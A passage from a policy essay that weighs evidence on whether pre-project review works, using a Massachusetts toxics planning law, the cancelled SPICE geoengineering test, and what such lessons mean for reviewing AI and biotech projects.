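Massachusetts passed a law of this kind in 1989, and one company there, Acushnet, shows how planning might have this effect. Acushnet used to spend $20,000 a year on a toxic solvent to clean oil from metal rings, but it switched to a water-based cleaner that was cheaper and worked just as well, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Chemical reaction*. The firm's director of environmental affairs said the law had prodded it to go further, although it was already committed to this sort of planning. Because the safer cleaner also saved money, nobody had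 to win an argument for it.

The evidence from factories has two weaknesses. The total weight of chemicals released is a crude measure of harm, since a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Plants also report their own releases, so a planning law could change what they report as well as what they emit. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution-prevention plans, explains that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can check the figures.

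### SPICE, a gate that held

Unlike the banks, hospitals and factories, which were reviewing familiar work, a British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was trying something new. Its researchers wanted to know whether spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. In October 2011 they planned to fly a balloon on a hose one kilometre up and spray a few bathtubs of water. According to The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled*, the test was environmentally harmless, but its results would have helped to design a 20-kilometre version that could deliver the particles.

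The SPICE project had a stage gate that barred the field test until there had been enough public consultation. The researchers announced the test in mid-September 2011 anyway. Later that month the project's advisers asked for more public discussion, as Physics Today's *UK geoengineering project put on hold* (2011) reports, and on 29 September the public agency funding the project delayed the test. One of the objections was that such research could distract politicians and scientists from cutting greenhouse gas emissions, so the reviewers had considered the purpose of the test and not just its equipment.

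The researchers cancelled the test in May 2012, partly because of a patent application. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the project, had applied to patent the balloon technology before anyone proposed SPICE. His co-applicants were his Cambridge colleague Chris Burgoyne and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised the workshop where the project began. The partners had since agreed not to profit from their results, and some of the team learned of the application only late on. Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, said this potential conflict of interest was a decisive factor in the cancellation (Nature's *A charter for geoengineering*).

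Hunt gave a different reason in Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*. He said the funder still hadn't given permission and "we've decided we've had enough of waiting".

The advisers and the funder were therefore responsible for a delay of about seven months, which helped to exhaust the researchers' patience, but they didn't reject the test. The patent seems to have contributed more to the cancellation, and the review might have dealt with it much earlier if someone had asked about financial interests at the start. The laboratory and computer work continued.

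Phil Macnaghten, who chaired the advisory panel, and Richard Owen, who designed the review process, wrote about what they would change. The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011), a blog by someone who went through the process, quotes them as saying that the framework should have existed before anyone conceived the project. They also thought that nobody should have announced a test date before the test had met the criteria. A public date makes every later question look like obstruction, and a company that announces a launch before its final review will have the same problem.

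### Which lessons carry over?

The finding that a new committee or a completed form may change very little probably applies to AI, synthetic biology and quantum computing too, because it concerns how people respond to being made to check their work. Engineers in a hurry are no less likely than surgeons to fill in a form without doing the checks.

The benefits of a checklist carry over only to hazards that people already understand. A checklist can remind surgeons to give antibiotics because they already know that antibiotics prevent infections. Similarly, reviewers could use one to check whether a model in training has internet access that it shouldn't have, which is what went wrong at OpenAI in September 2026, or whether a company is about to grow a microbe in a much larger tank than its biosafety committee approved. But nobody could have listed the danger of mirror bacteria before a group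 of scientists worked out that it might exist. Reviewers need time and a mix of knowledge to find such dangers, and none of these studies measured how well they do it.

The size of the effects doesn't carry over either. Researchers could measure these effects because the outcomes were common. About one patient in 70 died after surgery in the eight hospitals, and even the worst days in the banking study came about a dozen times a year. Suppose that one project in 10,000 causes a disaster and that early review would halve the risk. A study would need about 470,000 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. At the rate Microsoft reviews generative AI products, that would take more than 370 years.

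A company that wants to know whether its reviewers can catch a rare danger will have to test them some other way. It could add a few deliberately flawed proposals to the queue and count how many they miss. That would work best for known kinds of flaw, since somebody has to think of each flaw before planting it.

The incentives are different as well. When a bank takes too much risk, its shareholders lose money, and Acushnet saved money by giving up its solvent. Much of the harm from an engineered pathogen or a broken encryption method would fall on people who have no connection with the company responsible, so its managers have less reason to listen to a reviewer than a bank's managers do.

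SPICE is the only one of these cases in which reviewers held up something new because of what it might lead to. One case can't show how often that happens or whether the delay was a good thing. The delay was enforceable because the funder controlled the money, as the institute behind Stanford's ethics review did, and had no need to run the test itself, so the researchers had to wait or give up. A company that tied computing time or laboratory space to a review would probably need to give control of the review to someone who doesn't report to the head of the project.
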